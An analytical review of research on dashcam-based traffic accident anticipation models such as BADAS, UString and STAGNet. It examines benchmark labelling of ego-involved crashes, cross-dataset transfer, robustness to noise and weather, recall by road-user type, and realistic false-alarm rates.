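The most useful alarms for drivers come before most people would see a reason to act, which is also when false alarms are hardest to tell from real warnings. Some crashes happen too quickly for a warning to help. Moura and colleagues report that in a considerable share of Nexar's videos, the collision follows the first sign of danger within a few frames, much faster than a person can react.

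An automated car can use a shorter lead because it doesn't have to wait for a driver, but small differences in lead time still matter. In the simulated Euro NCAP scenarios, BADAS-3.0 with a single camera passed 55 of the 356 pairs when it had to plan at the last-chance instant and 135 when it planned half a second earlier.

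## Do the benchmark accidents involve the car carrying the camera?

Most of the accidents in DAD don't involve the car carrying the camera. Goldshmidt and colleagues checked DAD's test clips for their 2025 paper on BADAS and found that 92% of the accidents happened between other road users. The share was 40% to 44% in the videos they checked from DADA-2000 and DoTA. When they scored two older models only on accidents that involve the camera car, the models did little better than chance. This is probably partly because the footage was unfamiliar to the models, which lowers scores even when every accident in training and testing involves the camera car.

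### Whose accident should set off the alarm?

A driver who hears an alarm has a second or two to decide what to do. Braking is right if a van is pulling out in front, but if the alarm is for two motorbikes about to collide on the far side of a junction, braking hard helps nobody and could get the driver hit from behind. Goldshmidt and colleagues object that models trained on the usual datasets give the same alert for a crash two lanes away as for an imminent frontal collision. Vipulananthan, Mohottala and colleagues (2025) add in *STAGNet* that a driver assistance system can directly prevent only the accidents its own car would be in.

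The task usually covers all accidents, whether or not they involve the camera car. Bao and colleagues, for example, trained UString to predict whether any accident will happen in the given video. Goldshmidt and colleagues instead predict whether the camera car will be in a collision within a set time. They also count near misses as positive if the driver had to brake or swerve to avoid a collision.

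Predictions about other people's crashes are more useful to an automated car than to a human driver, because the car can ease off or leave a longer gap without anyone having to interpret an alarm. *VAGNet* suggests that accident anticipation could switch an automated vehicle into a defensive driving mode, although it too concentrates on ego-involved accidents. Goldshmidt and colleagues propose replacing the yes-or-no prediction with three levels (normal, warning and alert), which they think would suit automated driving in particular. A crash in the next lane could then be classed as a warning and a threat to the car itself as an alert.

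It isn't always clear whether an accident involves the camera car. If a lorry and a car collide 40 metres ahead in the same lane, the camera car isn't involved at that moment. It may hit the wreck two seconds later, though, so even a system meant only for drivers shouldn't ignore the crash.

### What the new labels show

Goldshmidt and colleagues checked by hand whether the camera car was directly involved in each accident. They discarded accidents in the first two seconds of a video because their model needs two seconds of footage before it can give a risk score.

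| Test set | Involve the camera car | Don't involve it | Share not involving it | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAD | 13 | 150 | 92.0% | 2 |
| DADA-2000 | 75 | 51 | 40.5% | 2 |
| DoTA | 327 | 255 | 43.8% | 16 |
| Nexar | 672 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The two discarded DAD clips are odd, since every accident in DAD should start 4.5 seconds into its clip, but they hardly affect the result. Other researchers had already noticed that few DAD accidents involve the camera car. Vipulananthan and colleagues cite the 2021 DSTA paper for an estimate of under 10%.

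The shares for the other two datasets are less certain, because Goldshmidt and colleagues checked only 128 videos from DADA-2000 and 598 from DoTA, and don't explain how they chose them. Fang and colleagues report in their survey that the ego-involved share of DoTA is 51.9%, which leaves about 48% for accidents that involve only others. For DADA-2000, *VAGNet* lists 938 usable ego-involved accidents, a little under half of the 2,000 videos. So the true share of accidents that involve only others may be closer to half in both datasets.

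The new labels matter most for DAD because, according to Huang and colleagues, it has no labels for the type of accident. CCD and DoTA already came with labels for whether the car carrying the camera was involved, and Fang and colleagues divided the accident types in DADA-2000 in the same way. Huang and colleagues report that A3D has such a label too. Researchers could therefore have reported separate scores for the two kinds of accident on these four datasets for years.

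On DAD, a model could miss all 13 accidents involving the camera car and still have a recall of 92%. The rise in DAD scores since 2016 therefore comes almost entirely from better prediction of crashes between other road users. The version of A3D that Bao and colleagues used leaves out accidents involving the camera car, so two of the three datasets on which they tested UString, DAD and A3D, contain almost no accidents that its alarms could have helped that car avoid.

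### The BADAS models and the clips they were tested on

Goldshmidt and colleagues built two models with the same design. Both start from V-JEPA 2, a video transformer that Meta trained to predict hidden parts of general video. Each model divides 16 frames, covering two seconds, into 2,048 blocks. Twelve learned filters weight the blocks by relevance, and a small network converts the result into a risk score. The team trained BADAS-Open on 1,500 videos that Nexar has made public, and the commercial version, BADAS-1.0, on 40,000 of the company's own videos, half of them collisions or near misses.

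Testing the models on DADA-2000 and DoTA required negative clips, which neither dataset has. Goldshmidt and colleagues took them from the start of the accident videos. If the human annotators first saw a reason to act at least 4.5 seconds into a video, its first four seconds became a negative clip. The advantage is that both kinds of clip come from the same cameras and roads, but few videos were long enough, so the method produced 38 negatives for DADA-2000 and 40 for DoTA.

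The length of these clips could also affect the scores. Every negative clip lasts four seconds, but many positive clips must be longer than 6.5 seconds, because that was DSTA's mean lead on DADA-2000. If a clip's score is the highest risk score of any frame, as it usually is, a longer clip has more chances to reach a high value. A model that gave each frame a random score would then rank positive clips above negative ones more often than not.

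A more important gap in the test is that Goldshmidt and colleagues removed the accidents between other road users instead of adding them to the negatives. This leaves 13 accidents and 301 clips of normal driving in the DAD test, without the 150 crashes that the camera car only filmed. The test therefore can't show whether the older models raise an alarm at such crashes, or whether BADAS stays silent. The researchers claim that training on these crashes leads to excessive false alarms on the road, which is plausible, but they didn't measure it. Crashes between other road users are rare, so alarms at the crashes themselves can't account for many of the false alarms a driver hears. The larger risk is that a model learns to react to ordinary traffic that resembles the run-up to such a crash, such as motorbikes crossing in front of each other.

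### How the older models did

The test included UString, DSTA and a simple forward-collision warning system from an open-source project. The warning system detects vehicles and lane markings and raises an alarm when an object comes within a set distance. The base rate is the AP that random scores would get on average.

| AP on | Base rate | UString | DSTA | Distance rule | BADAS-Open | BADAS-1.0 |
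|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAD | 4% | 6% | 6% | 11% | 66% | 94% |
| DADA-2000 | 66% | 69% | 74% | 77% | 87% | 90% |
| DoTA | 89% | 90% | 92% | 94% | 94% | 95% |
| Nexar | 50% | 48% | 53% | 58% | 86% | 91% |

The result on Nexar's balanced set is the most informative because the set is large (1,344 clips). BADAS-Open scores more than 30 points higher than the two older models on it, and with that many clips the difference is not due to chance.

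The scores on DoTA are all above 89%, but a model that raised the alarm on every clip would also score above 89%. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) separates the models better, because it doesn't depend on the share of accidents. On DoTA it was 0.54 for UString, 0.55 for DSTA and 0.70 for BADAS-Open, where 0.5 is chance. Goldshmidt and colleagues later published another comparison on the same clips with BADAS-2.0. In it, Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no training for the task, had an AP of 92% but an AUC of only 0.64.

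The distance rule also looks better by AUC than the paper's discussion suggests. It scored 0.69 on DoTA and 0.78 on DADA-2000, practically the same as BADAS-Open's 0.70 and 0.77. BADAS-Open was clearly ahead only on DAD and on Nexar's own videos.

DAD shows the largest gap, 6% against 66% or 94%, but it is based on only 13 accidents. If a model ranked 12 of them above every negative clip and the last one below 100 negatives, its AP would be 93%, so a single clip can lower AP by seven points. The older models' AUC of about 0.6 has a margin of error of roughly 0.17 either way, so they could be no better than chance or moderately good. Their 6% also isn't comparable with the 54% or 72% that UString scored on the full DAD test set, because the base rate there is 35%.

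The paper gives the size of the DAD set as 314 clips in its description of the data but 116 in its results. The scores suggest that 314 is right. With 13 accidents among 116 clips, a model would get an AP of 6% only by ranking all or nearly all the accidents below every negative clip, and its AUC would be close to zero. But UString and DSTA had AUCs of 0.61 and 0.59. Goldshmidt and colleagues also give 314 in their paper on BADAS-3.0.

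### Were the older models wrong about whose accident, or just far from home?

Goldshmidt and colleagues blame the mismatch between training data and real driving, especially the accidents that don't involve the camera car. UString and DSTA did learn a different task, so it would be unfair to call them failures for doing poorly on this one. But the models differed in much more than their task. BADAS-Open had a far more powerful video network and had learned from Nexar footage.

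The paper also doesn't say which videos UString and DSTA were trained on. It describes UString as a network with an adaptive loss and cites the 2018 paper on AdaLEA, a different model, as its source. The researchers presumably ran the public UString program, but readers can't be sure. Both networks were designed for five-second clips, but Nexar's test videos must be longer, because the models' warnings came on average more than nine seconds before the accident.

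*VAGNet*, by a team at the University of Moratuwa, helps to separate these explanations. The team trained UString, a network from 2020, on Nexar's videos, using the dataset's own split into training and test videos. UString's AP rose from 48% without this training to 73.3% with it. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because the team cut its training videos to five seconds, but the second is much closer to BADAS-Open's 86%. UString's design evidently doesn't prevent it from learning to predict accidents that involve the camera car.

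The choice of video network and how it is trained also affect the scores. When the Moratuwa team replaced the modern video features in its model with features from VGG-16, the older image network, AP on Nexar fell from 81% to 63%. Goldshmidt and colleagues got 71% with V-JEPA 2 when they left its general training unchanged and added a simple output layer, and 93% when they trained the whole network on Nexar's videos. Both versions used the same accidents, so ego-involved training data alone doesn't explain the high scores.

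None of these comparisons isolates the effect of training on other people's accidents. To measure it, researchers could train one network twice on DoTA, once on all accidents and once on only the ego-involved ones, with equal numbers of clips, and test both versions on the same videos. The negative clips would have to include crashes between other people. DoTA has enough labeled accidents of both kinds, but none of the papers discussed here reports this experiment.

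### Moving from one dataset to another

The other explanation is that these models transfer badly to any new dataset. Networks trained on CCD and tested on DAD, or the reverse, had already scored close to the base rate, but those two datasets differ in the kinds of accident as well as in the footage. To remove the difference in kinds of accident, Vipulananthan and colleagues took only ego-involved accidents from DADA-2000 and DoTA. They cut all the videos into five-second clips and made the negatives from normal driving in the same two datasets. Then they trained each model on one dataset and tested it on the other. STAGNet is their own model, and it builds on Graph(Graph), a model from 2024.

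| Tested on | Model | AP, trained on the same dataset | AP, trained on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| DADA-2000 (base rate 41%) | UString | 64% | 48% |
| | Graph(Graph) | 84% | 61% |
| | STAGNet | 95% | 67% |
| DoTA (base rate 50%) | UString | 75% | 56% |
| | Graph(Graph) | 84% | 69% |
| | STAGNet | 93% | 80% |

All three models lost between 12 and 28 points. UString scored only six or seven points above the base rate, even though every accident in its training and test data involved the camera car. That is close to its result in the test by Goldshmidt and colleagues, so unfamiliar footage alone might have brought UString near chance in that test, whatever accidents it had learned from.

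Vipulananthan and colleagues attribute the losses to video quality. DoTA's videos have a higher bit rate, so objects have sharper edges and movement is smoother, while DADA-2000's show more compression damage. A model that relies on the fine detail in DoTA's videos can't do so with DADA-2000's. This is a reasonable guess, but they didn't test it, for instance by compressing DoTA's videos to the same quality. The datasets also mark the start of an accident at different points, so the positive clips cut from them probably don't show the same stage of the event.

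STAGNet transferred better than UString. When trained on DADA-2000 and tested on DoTA, it covered 60% of the distance between the base rate and a perfect score, compared with 11% for UString. STAGNet describes each frame with a network that tracks movement over several frames, while UString uses single images. That may be why it transfers better, because a different camera changes a car's appearance more than the way the car approaches. But the best score on DADA-2000 for a model trained on another dataset is still only 67%, and the same model gets 95% when trained on DADA-2000 itself.

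BADAS-Open faced the same difficulty on DAD, DADA-2000 and DoTA, because it was trained only on Nexar's videos. It still had a higher AUC than UString and DSTA on all three. Its AUC was lower on DADA-2000 and DoTA (0.77 and 0.70) than on Nexar's test set (0.88), so part of its lead on Nexar's test set probably comes from having trained on Nexar's videos.

### Scores that changed, and who reported them

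BADAS-Open's scores on the three outside datasets are much higher in the November 2026 paper on BADAS-3.0 than they were in 2025, although the number of clips in each hasn't changed. Its AP rose from 66% to 89% on DAD, from 87% to 99% on DADA-2000 and from 94% to 99.8% on DoTA. BADAS-1.0's AP also rose to about 99% or more on DADA-2000 and DoTA, but it fell from 94% to 89% on DAD. The researchers don't explain the changes.

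A different scoring method is the most likely cause, because two finished models are unlikely to improve together. The later papers slide the two-second window along the video and score every position. If the window reached the crash itself, the models could get near-perfect scores by recognising the accident, but this is a guess.

The change affects comparisons between BADAS models. The April 2026 paper compared BADAS-2.0's AUC of 0.99 on DoTA with the old figure of 0.72 for BADAS-1.0, which makes the improvement look large. In the November paper, the two models' APs on DoTA are nearly the same, at 99.9% and 99.8%. UString and DSTA don't appear in the later comparisons, so the size of their gap to BADAS under the newer scoring is unknown.

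Most of these results come from Nexar, which sells the technology. On a page about AI dashcams, the company advertises that BADAS predicts collisions 4.9 seconds before impact with an AP of 0.948, ranks first on four academic benchmarks and alerts drivers through Nexar's app. In the 2025 paper, 4.9 seconds is BADAS-Open's mean lead on Nexar's test set, where its AP was 0.86. BADAS-1.0 was more accurate on the same set and had a mean lead of 3.9 seconds. Nexar advertises the longer lead as time to brake, but the paper warns that a long lead may only mean that the alarm came too early.

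The company has a commercial interest in the results, but it has published BADAS-Open's weights and the new labels, so anyone can repeat the test. The count of ego-involved accidents in DAD already has outside support. The comparison between BADAS-Open and the older models doesn't yet seem to have any, because the Moratuwa team used its own selection of clips and didn't include a BADAS model.

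## What happens with degraded video and rare kinds of accident?

There are no good measurements of how much accuracy anticipation models lose in glare or behind a dirty windscreen. Most published tests add random noise to the data, which the models handle fairly well, but random noise has little in common with the effect of a wet lens. The evidence on rare kinds of accident is better. BADAS-2.0, which predicts collisions involving the car carrying the camera, fails to warn of about one in five incidents with animals, more than twice the miss rate for any other group in the same test.

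### What counts as clean video?

In a clean test, researchers score the clips without adding rain, glare, dirt, blur, compression or dropped frames. Liu and colleagues argue that existing methods assume clean input, but cameras in real cars often face rain, glare, blur or missing pixels.

Clean clips can still be poor footage. Zhou lists fog, wet roads, blur, lens flare and reflections among the conditions in Nexar's videos. But dataset builders choose short clips in which a viewer can see what happens. DoTA, for example, excludes videos in which the accident wasn't visible. A system in a car has to keep working even when the camera's view is unreadable.

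CCD's labels for weather and time of day would allow separate scores for each condition, but none of the papers discussed here reports such scores. Liao and colleagues describe the labels but give only one AP and one mTTA for the whole dataset. Separate scores might not be very informative, because the test set has few crashes in rain or snow and nearly every model's overall score is close to 100%. Researchers would also need normal clips filmed in the same weather. Otherwise a model could do well on the rainy crashes by treating rain as a sign of danger.

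### Tests with random noise

Liu and colleagues, whose 2026 model has the highest published AP on DAD, ran the fullest noise test, using Gaussian and impulse noise. Gaussian noise adds a random amount to every value in the data, and its level σ is the typical size of that amount. Impulse noise drastically changes only some of the values, like black and white specks scattered over a picture.

| Noise | CCD: AP | CCD: mTTA | A3D: AP | A3D: mTTA |
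|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 4.29 s | 95.7% | 4.60 s |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 99.6% | 4.00 s | 94.3% | 4.10 s |
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 99.6% | 4.04 s | 95.3% | 4.23 s |
| Gaussian, σ = 5 | 99.6% | 4.35 s | 95.2% | 3.98 s |
| Gaussian, σ = 10 | 98.0% | 3.43 s | 92.9% | 3.97 s |
| Gaussian, σ = 20 | 91.6% | 3.05 s | 92.9% | 3.96 s |
| Impulse, 10% | 99.5% | 4.54 s | 95.3% | 4.06 s |
| Impulse, 20% | 99.6% | 4.33 s | 95.7% | 4.37 s |
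| Impulse, 30% | 99.2% | 4.22 s | 93.1% | 3.60 s |
| Impulse, 50% | 98.0% | 3.38 s | 91.6% | 3.79 s |

At the highest level of Gaussian noise, AP fell by 8.2 points on CCD and 2.8 on A3D. The loss on A3D is more serious, because a model that always raises the alarm scores about 90.5% on this version of A3D and 33.3% on CCD. The noise removed about half of the model's advantage over that baseline on A3D and an eighth on CCD. With 50% impulse noise, AP on A3D was only about a point above the baseline, so Liu and colleagues seem generous in calling the model's output at that level usable.

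mTTA on CCD rose slightly at σ = 5, from 4.29 to 4.35 seconds, and again with 10% impulse noise. Noise can't make a crash visible sooner. It may have pushed some risk scores over low thresholds early in the clip, or the changes may be chance. The results do jump around. On A3D, for instance, AP was lower at σ = 0.5 than at σ = 5. This version of A3D has 240 test clips, of which only about 23 show no accident if the mix is the same as in the whole dataset, so a few clips could account for a difference of a point.

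Liu and colleagues credit the model's denoising component with the good results, but their own comparison on CCD doesn't support this. At σ = 20, the full model had an AP of 91.6%, and a version without any denoising had 91.0%. At σ = 10, the version without denoising was slightly ahead, at 98.2% against 98.0%. Either the rest of the network handles this noise without the denoising component, or CCD is so easy that a model can lose a lot of detail and still score well.

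### Noise in the picture or in the features?

The effect of a given noise level depends on what the noise is added to. On the usual 0–255 brightness scale, noise at σ = 0.5 is invisible, and noise at σ = 20 makes a picture grainy but easy to read. Liu and colleagues describe their impulse noise as pixel corruption, but they don't specify whether they added the Gaussian noise to the pictures or to the features extracted from them.

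An earlier paper with the same lead author, *ROAR* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the noise was added to the features. *ROAR* tested another model on the same version of A3D. It added noise to feature vectors rather than pixels because the publishers of some datasets had deleted part of the original video. The noise was meant to represent fog, heavy rain and poor light. AP fell from 95.3% without noise to 94.9% at a variance of 0.5 and 92.3% at a variance of 20 (σ of about 4.5). At the higher variance, the model lost more than 60% of its advantage over always raising the alarm.

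*ROAR* also compares its model's scores on noisy data with older models' scores on clean data, and its model still beats nearly all of them. This shows that the new model starts from a higher score, but not whether noise would have hurt the older models more.

In *SECURE*, Wang, Wang and Lai (2026) tested CRASH, a model from 2024, by adding Gaussian noise to the features of each frame. On DAD, its AP fell from 67.2% to 65.8% at σ = 0.1 and 63.4% at σ = 0.2. On CCD, AP barely changed, from 99.5% to 99.2%, although mTTA dropped by more than half a second. CCD is a poor dataset for detecting damage from noise because every model is nearly perfect on it. Unfortunately, the larger noise test by Liu and colleagues covers CCD and A3D but not DAD.

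Wang and colleagues then trained CRASH further so that small changes to the features, chosen to do as much harm as possible, would barely alter its output. The resulting model lost only 0.4 points on DAD at σ = 0.2, which is good evidence that training can make a network less sensitive to this kind of noise. They also added noise to some of the network's weights. This doesn't simulate bad video, but it shows that damaging a model can improve its mTTA. CRASH's AP on DAD fell to 44.7%, not far above the 35.4% for always raising the alarm, while its mTTA rose from 3.02 to 3.12 seconds.

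Adding noise to features also fails to test object detection, the step where bad weather probably does the most harm. CRASH and the two models by Liu and colleagues first run an object detector on each frame. In heavy rain the detector may miss a motorbike, and then the network gets no separate description of it. When noise is added after the detector has processed a clean frame, every road user it found is still in the data, but with a less exact description.

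### Missing frames

*Eyes on the Road, Mind Beyond Vision* (2025) has one of the few tests with missing data. It removes 10%, 20% or 50% of the observations in DADA-2000's test clips and compares its own model, CAMERA, with two older ones. The table gives AP for models trained on three-quarters of the training set.

| Model | Nothing removed | 10% removed | 20% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
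| DRIVE | 71.7% | 65.5% | 63.1% | 60.5% |
| LOTVS-CAP | 75.8% | 75.1% | 75.1% | 73.9% |
| CAMERA | 76.4% | 79.5% | 78.1% | 74.5% |

Removing 10% of the observations lowered DRIVE's score by six points, while removing half lowered LOTVS-CAP's by only two. CAMERA's AP rose by three points with 10% removed, and by almost five in a second series with less training data. Losing information shouldn't improve a prediction, so the results must vary by several points for other reasons, and CAMERA's 0.6-point lead over LOTVS-CAP in the last column is too small to show that CAMERA is better.

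If the missing observations are whole frames scattered at random, even the hardest setting is mild. DADA-2000 runs at 30 frames per second, and half of that rate is more than the 10 in CCD or the eight that the BADAS models use. A one-second freeze loses as many frames as dropping every other frame for two seconds, but it can hide a child running into the road. CAMERA may also have an unrealistic advantage, because it reads each window of video both forwards and backwards. If the window extends beyond the moment being scored, CAMERA can fill a gap from later frames, which a system in a moving car wouldn't have yet.

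### Why random noise is a poor substitute for a wet lens

Random noise differs from frame to frame and pixel to pixel, so it largely cancels out when a network combines many values. Averaging n independent errors divides their typical size by the square root of n. Averaging a still part of the scene over 16 frames reduces noise at σ = 20 to σ = 5, and averaging a block of 16 by 16 pixels within one frame reduces it to σ = 1.25. Networks don't compute plain averages, and moving objects limit what they can combine, but combining values still reduces the noise.

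Liu and colleagues argue that a model can overcome corrupted frames by accumulating weak signals over time. That should work for random noise, but it works much less well for raindrops or dirt on the lens. A raindrop may stay in the same place for several seconds and distort the same part of every frame in the same way, so the average of 16 frames is as wrong as any one of them. If a smear of dirt blocks part of the view, waiting brings no new information about what is behind it.

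The position of the damage matters too. Random noise degrades the whole picture slightly but leaves large shapes recognisable. In the invented motorbike clip from earlier, a single drop over the mouth of the side road would hide the motorbike and leave the rest of the street sharp. That picture would score higher than the noisy one on most measures of image quality, but a model couldn't predict the crash from it. Night glare is even worse, because the light often comes from an approaching vehicle, which may itself be the danger or may hide a pedestrian crossing in front of it.

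Bad weather may also cause false alarms. Liu and colleagues show an example clip from DAD of a rainy junction with several moving vehicles, where two versions of their model raise the alarm although no accident follows, but one clip isn't enough to show that the rain caused the false alarms.

Researchers have so far used more realistic corruption mainly in training. For BADAS, Goldshmidt and colleagues altered some of the training clips with artificial rain, snow, shadows, motion blur and changes in brightness. This raised AP from 92.2% to 93.1%, or from 92.4% to 93.9% when they also trained on each positive clip twice as often. They measured the gain on ordinary clips, so it's unclear whether the model improved in rain.

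None of the papers discussed here reports how scores change when lens drops, glare or heavy compression are added to test clips. The experiment wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could draw a blurred drop in the same place on every original frame of a clip, then run the complete system, including the object detector. Placing the drop over the hazard in one version and over empty sky in another would show how much of the loss in score comes from hidden road users. They should keep the alarm threshold from the clean clips, since a driver won't reset it when rain starts.

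### Scores in real rain, snow and fog

Another approach is to collect accidents that happened in bad weather. For BADAS-2.0, Goldshmidt and colleagues built a test set of 888 nine-second clips in ten groups, three of which are rain, snow and fog. They report early-warning recall, the share of events for which the model raises an alarm before the event. The table shows this recall for BADAS-1.0, BADAS-2.0 and Flash-Lite, the smallest version of BADAS-2.0. The paper doesn't list the number of events per group, but the counts below reproduce all of its percentages.

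| Group | Events | BADAS-1.0 | BADAS-2.0 | Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 109 | 66.1% | 78.9% | 67.0% |
| Pedestrian | 79 | 94.9% | 93.7% | 87.3% |
| Intersection | 54 | 94.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rain | 37 | 94.6% | 94.6% | 91.9% |
| Infrastructure | 32 | 68.8% | 90.6% | 87.5% |
| Passing or overtaking | 30 | 96.7% | 100% | 96.7% |
| Cyclist | 30 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Motorcyclist | 25 | 92.0% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
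| Snow | 25 | 92.0% | 100% | 96.0% |
| Fog | 14 | 100% | 100% | 92.9% |
| All | 435 | 85.5% | 91.3% | 85.5% |

All three models did better in rain, snow and fog than they did overall. This is encouraging, and more relevant than any of the noise tests because the weather is real. But the groups are small, so a model that catches only four in five foggy accidents would still catch all 14 in the fog group by chance about one time in 23.

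The way the team found the clips may also inflate the models' results. They ran BADAS-1.0 over millions of drives and sent the clips with high risk scores to human reviewers, and they searched Nexar's video archive for rare conditions. A BADAS model had therefore already flagged every event found by the first method. Reviewers then checked every clip for quality, which may have removed the footage most obscured by rain or dirt.

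The table has no group for night driving, although Goldshmidt and colleagues say the older training data is weak on night-time junctions. Each event seems to count in only one group, since the group totals add up to the overall figure. The table therefore can't show how well a model spots a pedestrian in the rain, which is presumably harder than either condition alone.

The paper also reports F1, which combines precision and recall. F1 is less useful here because each clip continues for three seconds after the event, so a model can get credit for recognising an accident it failed to predict. BADAS-2.0 has a perfect F1 of 1.000 for infrastructure, which includes buildings, fences and poles, but its early-warning recall there is 90.6%. Three of the 32 alarms must therefore have come too late.

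### Pedestrians, cyclists and animals

The first BADAS paper showed that performance depends on what the car is about to hit. With the threshold set at 0.85, Goldshmidt and colleagues found that BADAS-Open had the highest recall for ordinary vehicles and slightly lower recall for lorries and buses. Recall was noticeably lower for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and much lower still for animals.

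They attribute this to the training videos, which lacked such cases. BADAS-1.0 was trained on far more videos and warned of 92% to 95% of the events involving pedestrians and two-wheeled vehicles in the later test, which supports that explanation for those events. The two tests used different clips and thresholds, so this is only a rough comparison. More data helped less with animals, and BADAS-1.0 still missed a third of those events.

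The size of objects in the frame probably plays a part too. The BADAS models shrink every frame to 256 by 256 pixels. With a dashcam like the one Goldshmidt and colleagues describe for BADAS-3.0, a car 20 metres ahead is then about 14 pixels wide, and a pedestrian about four. At 50 km/h, a vehicle covers 20 metres in 1.4 seconds.

For BADAS-2.0, the developers increased the training set to 178,500 videos. They searched the archive with BADAS-1.0 and also searched it specifically for animal crossings, presumably because BADAS-1.0 would mostly have found dangers it already detected. Recall for animals rose from 66.1% to 78.9%, or 14 more events out of 109. The developers credit the new data, but they also changed the network.

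Goldshmidt and colleagues argue that some of the remaining misses are unavoidable because animals often enter the road with almost no warning. The lead times are consistent with this. When BADAS-2.0 did warn of an animal, it did so 0.84 seconds ahead on average, compared with 1.31 seconds for all groups. With 0.84 seconds of warning, a driver who needs a second to react would hit the animal before braking. An automated car could brake at once, but at 50 km/h, braking at 6 m/s², it would need about 1.2 seconds to avoid the collision. It would still hit the animal, though at a lower speed.

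### How an average hides the weak groups

Two models with the same overall recall can miss different kinds of accident. BADAS-1.0 and Flash-Lite each warned of 372 of the 435 events, a recall of 85.5%. But BADAS-1.0 missed four of the 79 pedestrian events and Flash-Lite missed ten, while BADAS-1.0 missed ten infrastructure events and Flash-Lite missed four. A carmaker choosing between them for city traffic would want to compare their recall on each kind of accident.

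This test set at least contains many rare events, a quarter of which involve animals. In an ordinary test set, the effect is much stronger. Suppose 490 of 500 accidents involve other vehicles and ten involve animals, and a model predicts 90% of the vehicle accidents. Its overall recall is 88.2% if it misses every animal accident and 90.2% if it predicts them all. Researchers could easily attribute such a small difference to chance or a slightly better training run.

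A benchmark's average score sometimes leaves out rare kinds of accident entirely. BADAS-Open scored an AP of 86% on the Nexar test set, but that set supplied only the vehicle category in the comparison of road users, and the team had to add other footage for the rest. The 86% is therefore very weak evidence of how well the model anticipates accidents involving pedestrians or deer.

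## How many false alarms would a driver get?

About a third of the clips in DAD and CCD contain an accident, but an average American driver goes about 26 years between police-reported crashes. A system with good benchmark scores could therefore raise hundreds of thousands of false alarms for every crash it predicts. Zhao and colleagues address part of this problem by scoring models only where false alarms stay under a limit. Their usual limit still allows far more false alarms than drivers have accepted on the road.

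### How rare are crashes?

US police recorded about 6.18 million crashes in 2024, when vehicles covered 3.29 trillion miles, according to *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. That is one crash every 533,000 miles, but many crashes involve more than one vehicle, and any of those vehicles could carry a dashcam. The National Safety Council, an American non-profit, lists NHTSA's estimate of 10.9 million vehicles in those crashes, so a single vehicle is in a recorded crash about once every 301,000 miles.

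The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *American Driving Survey* (2025) found that drivers drove an average of 31.1 miles in 60.4 minutes a day in 2024, or about 31 miles per hour. At that speed, 301,000 miles take about 9,700 hours, or 26 years of driving for the average driver.

Many minor crashes never reach the police. The National Safety Council estimates that 23.3 million vehicles were in crashes of any kind, which shortens the gap between crashes to about 4,600 hours of driving, or twelve and a half years. In DAD's mix of clips, an accident comes every 14 seconds. Recorded crashes are about 2.5 million times rarer than that for a real car, although the comparison isn't exact because most accidents in DAD don't involve the car with the camera.

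### Precision on the road

Suppose a system catches 80% of crashes and raises a false alarm in 10% of five-second stretches of safe driving. That would be a good result on DAD, where the 2016 system had a false alarm rate of 34% at the same recall. Precision then depends on the base rate b, the share of stretches that end in a crash:

precision = recall × b ÷ (recall × b + false alarm rate × (1 − b))

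In DAD's test set, 35.4% of the clips contain a crash, and the system's precision is 81%. In real driving, 9,700 hours contain about 7 million five-second stretches, and only one ends in a recorded crash. The same system's precision falls to about 0.0001%, or one correct alarm in 870,000.

| False alarm rate per five-second stretch | False alarms per hour | False alarms for each crash caught |
|---|---|---|
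| 34% (the 2016 system on DAD) | 246 | 3 million |
| 10% | 72 | 870,000 |
| 1% | 7.2 | 87,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.7 | 8,700 |

The table assumes 80% recall throughout, which is generous in the lower rows, because a stricter threshold also misses more crashes.

These figures are rough and may be too pessimistic for several reasons. DAD's negative clips come from crowded Taiwanese streets, in videos that also contain a crash, and a model would probably raise fewer false alarms on an empty motorway. One long false alarm may cover two neighbouring stretches and be counted twice. Counting unreported crashes roughly halves the last column. Alarms before near misses are useful to a driver, but they count as false in the table because no crash follows. Even if these factors together reduced the numbers a hundredfold, a system with a 10% false alarm rate would still give thousands of false alarms for each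 crash it caught.

The benchmarks are also too small to show whether a system is much better than this. DAD's 301 negative test clips add up to 25 minutes of driving. Even if a model raised no false alarms on these clips, its true rate could be as high as 1% per clip (the upper 95% confidence limit), or about seven false alarms an hour.

### Recall and lead time under a limit

Zhao and colleagues score only the part of the ROC curve where the false alarm rate is below a limit λ, normally 0.1:

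AUC(λ) = (1 ÷ λ) × ∫₀^λ recall(f) df

Here recall(f) is the recall at false alarm rate f, so the score is the average recall over all false alarm rates from zero to the limit λ. The formula in the paper omits the division by λ, but without it no score could exceed 0.1 at the usual limit, and the paper reports scores as high as 0.84. A perfect model scores 1 at any limit, while random guessing scores half the limit, or 0.5 when λ is 1 and 0.05 when λ is 0.1.

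They calculate this score at three horizons. Each segment is half a second long. Positive segments end 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds before the accident, and negative ones show accident-free driving. The mean AUC is the average of the three scores. This is stricter than the usual scoring of whole clips, because an alarm just before impact can't make up for the lack of one a second earlier.

The matching mTTA averages the lead time only over thresholds that keep the false alarm rate under the limit. It counts lead time from the anomaly onset and scores a missed accident as zero seconds. A model that always raises the alarm no longer benefits, because its false alarm rate of 100% is over the limit.

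### Predicting when the crash will come

Their model differs from earlier ones mainly in that it learns to predict the chance of the accident happening at each tenth of a second over the next two seconds. One network processes five frames together, covering half a second of video, to extract the scene's appearance and movement. A second network, a transformer, then produces 20 scores, one for each of those chances.

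If a training snippet ends 1.2 seconds before a crash, the target is 1 for the twelfth score and 0 for the other 19. If the crash is more than two seconds away, every target is 0, so the network never has to learn that a calm street several seconds before a crash is dangerous. Setting the targets requires knowing only when the accident happened, not when the danger began.

Uncertainty about a crash's timing lowers the scores. Suppose a crash is certain, but the model gives it an equal 10% chance of happening in each of ten tenth-of-a-second intervals. Errors on the positive target count ten times as much in training, so the best score for each interval is about 0.53, compared with 1 if the timing were known. Since the alarm depends on the highest single score, a distant crash is less likely to reach the threshold than an imminent one, even if both are equally certain.

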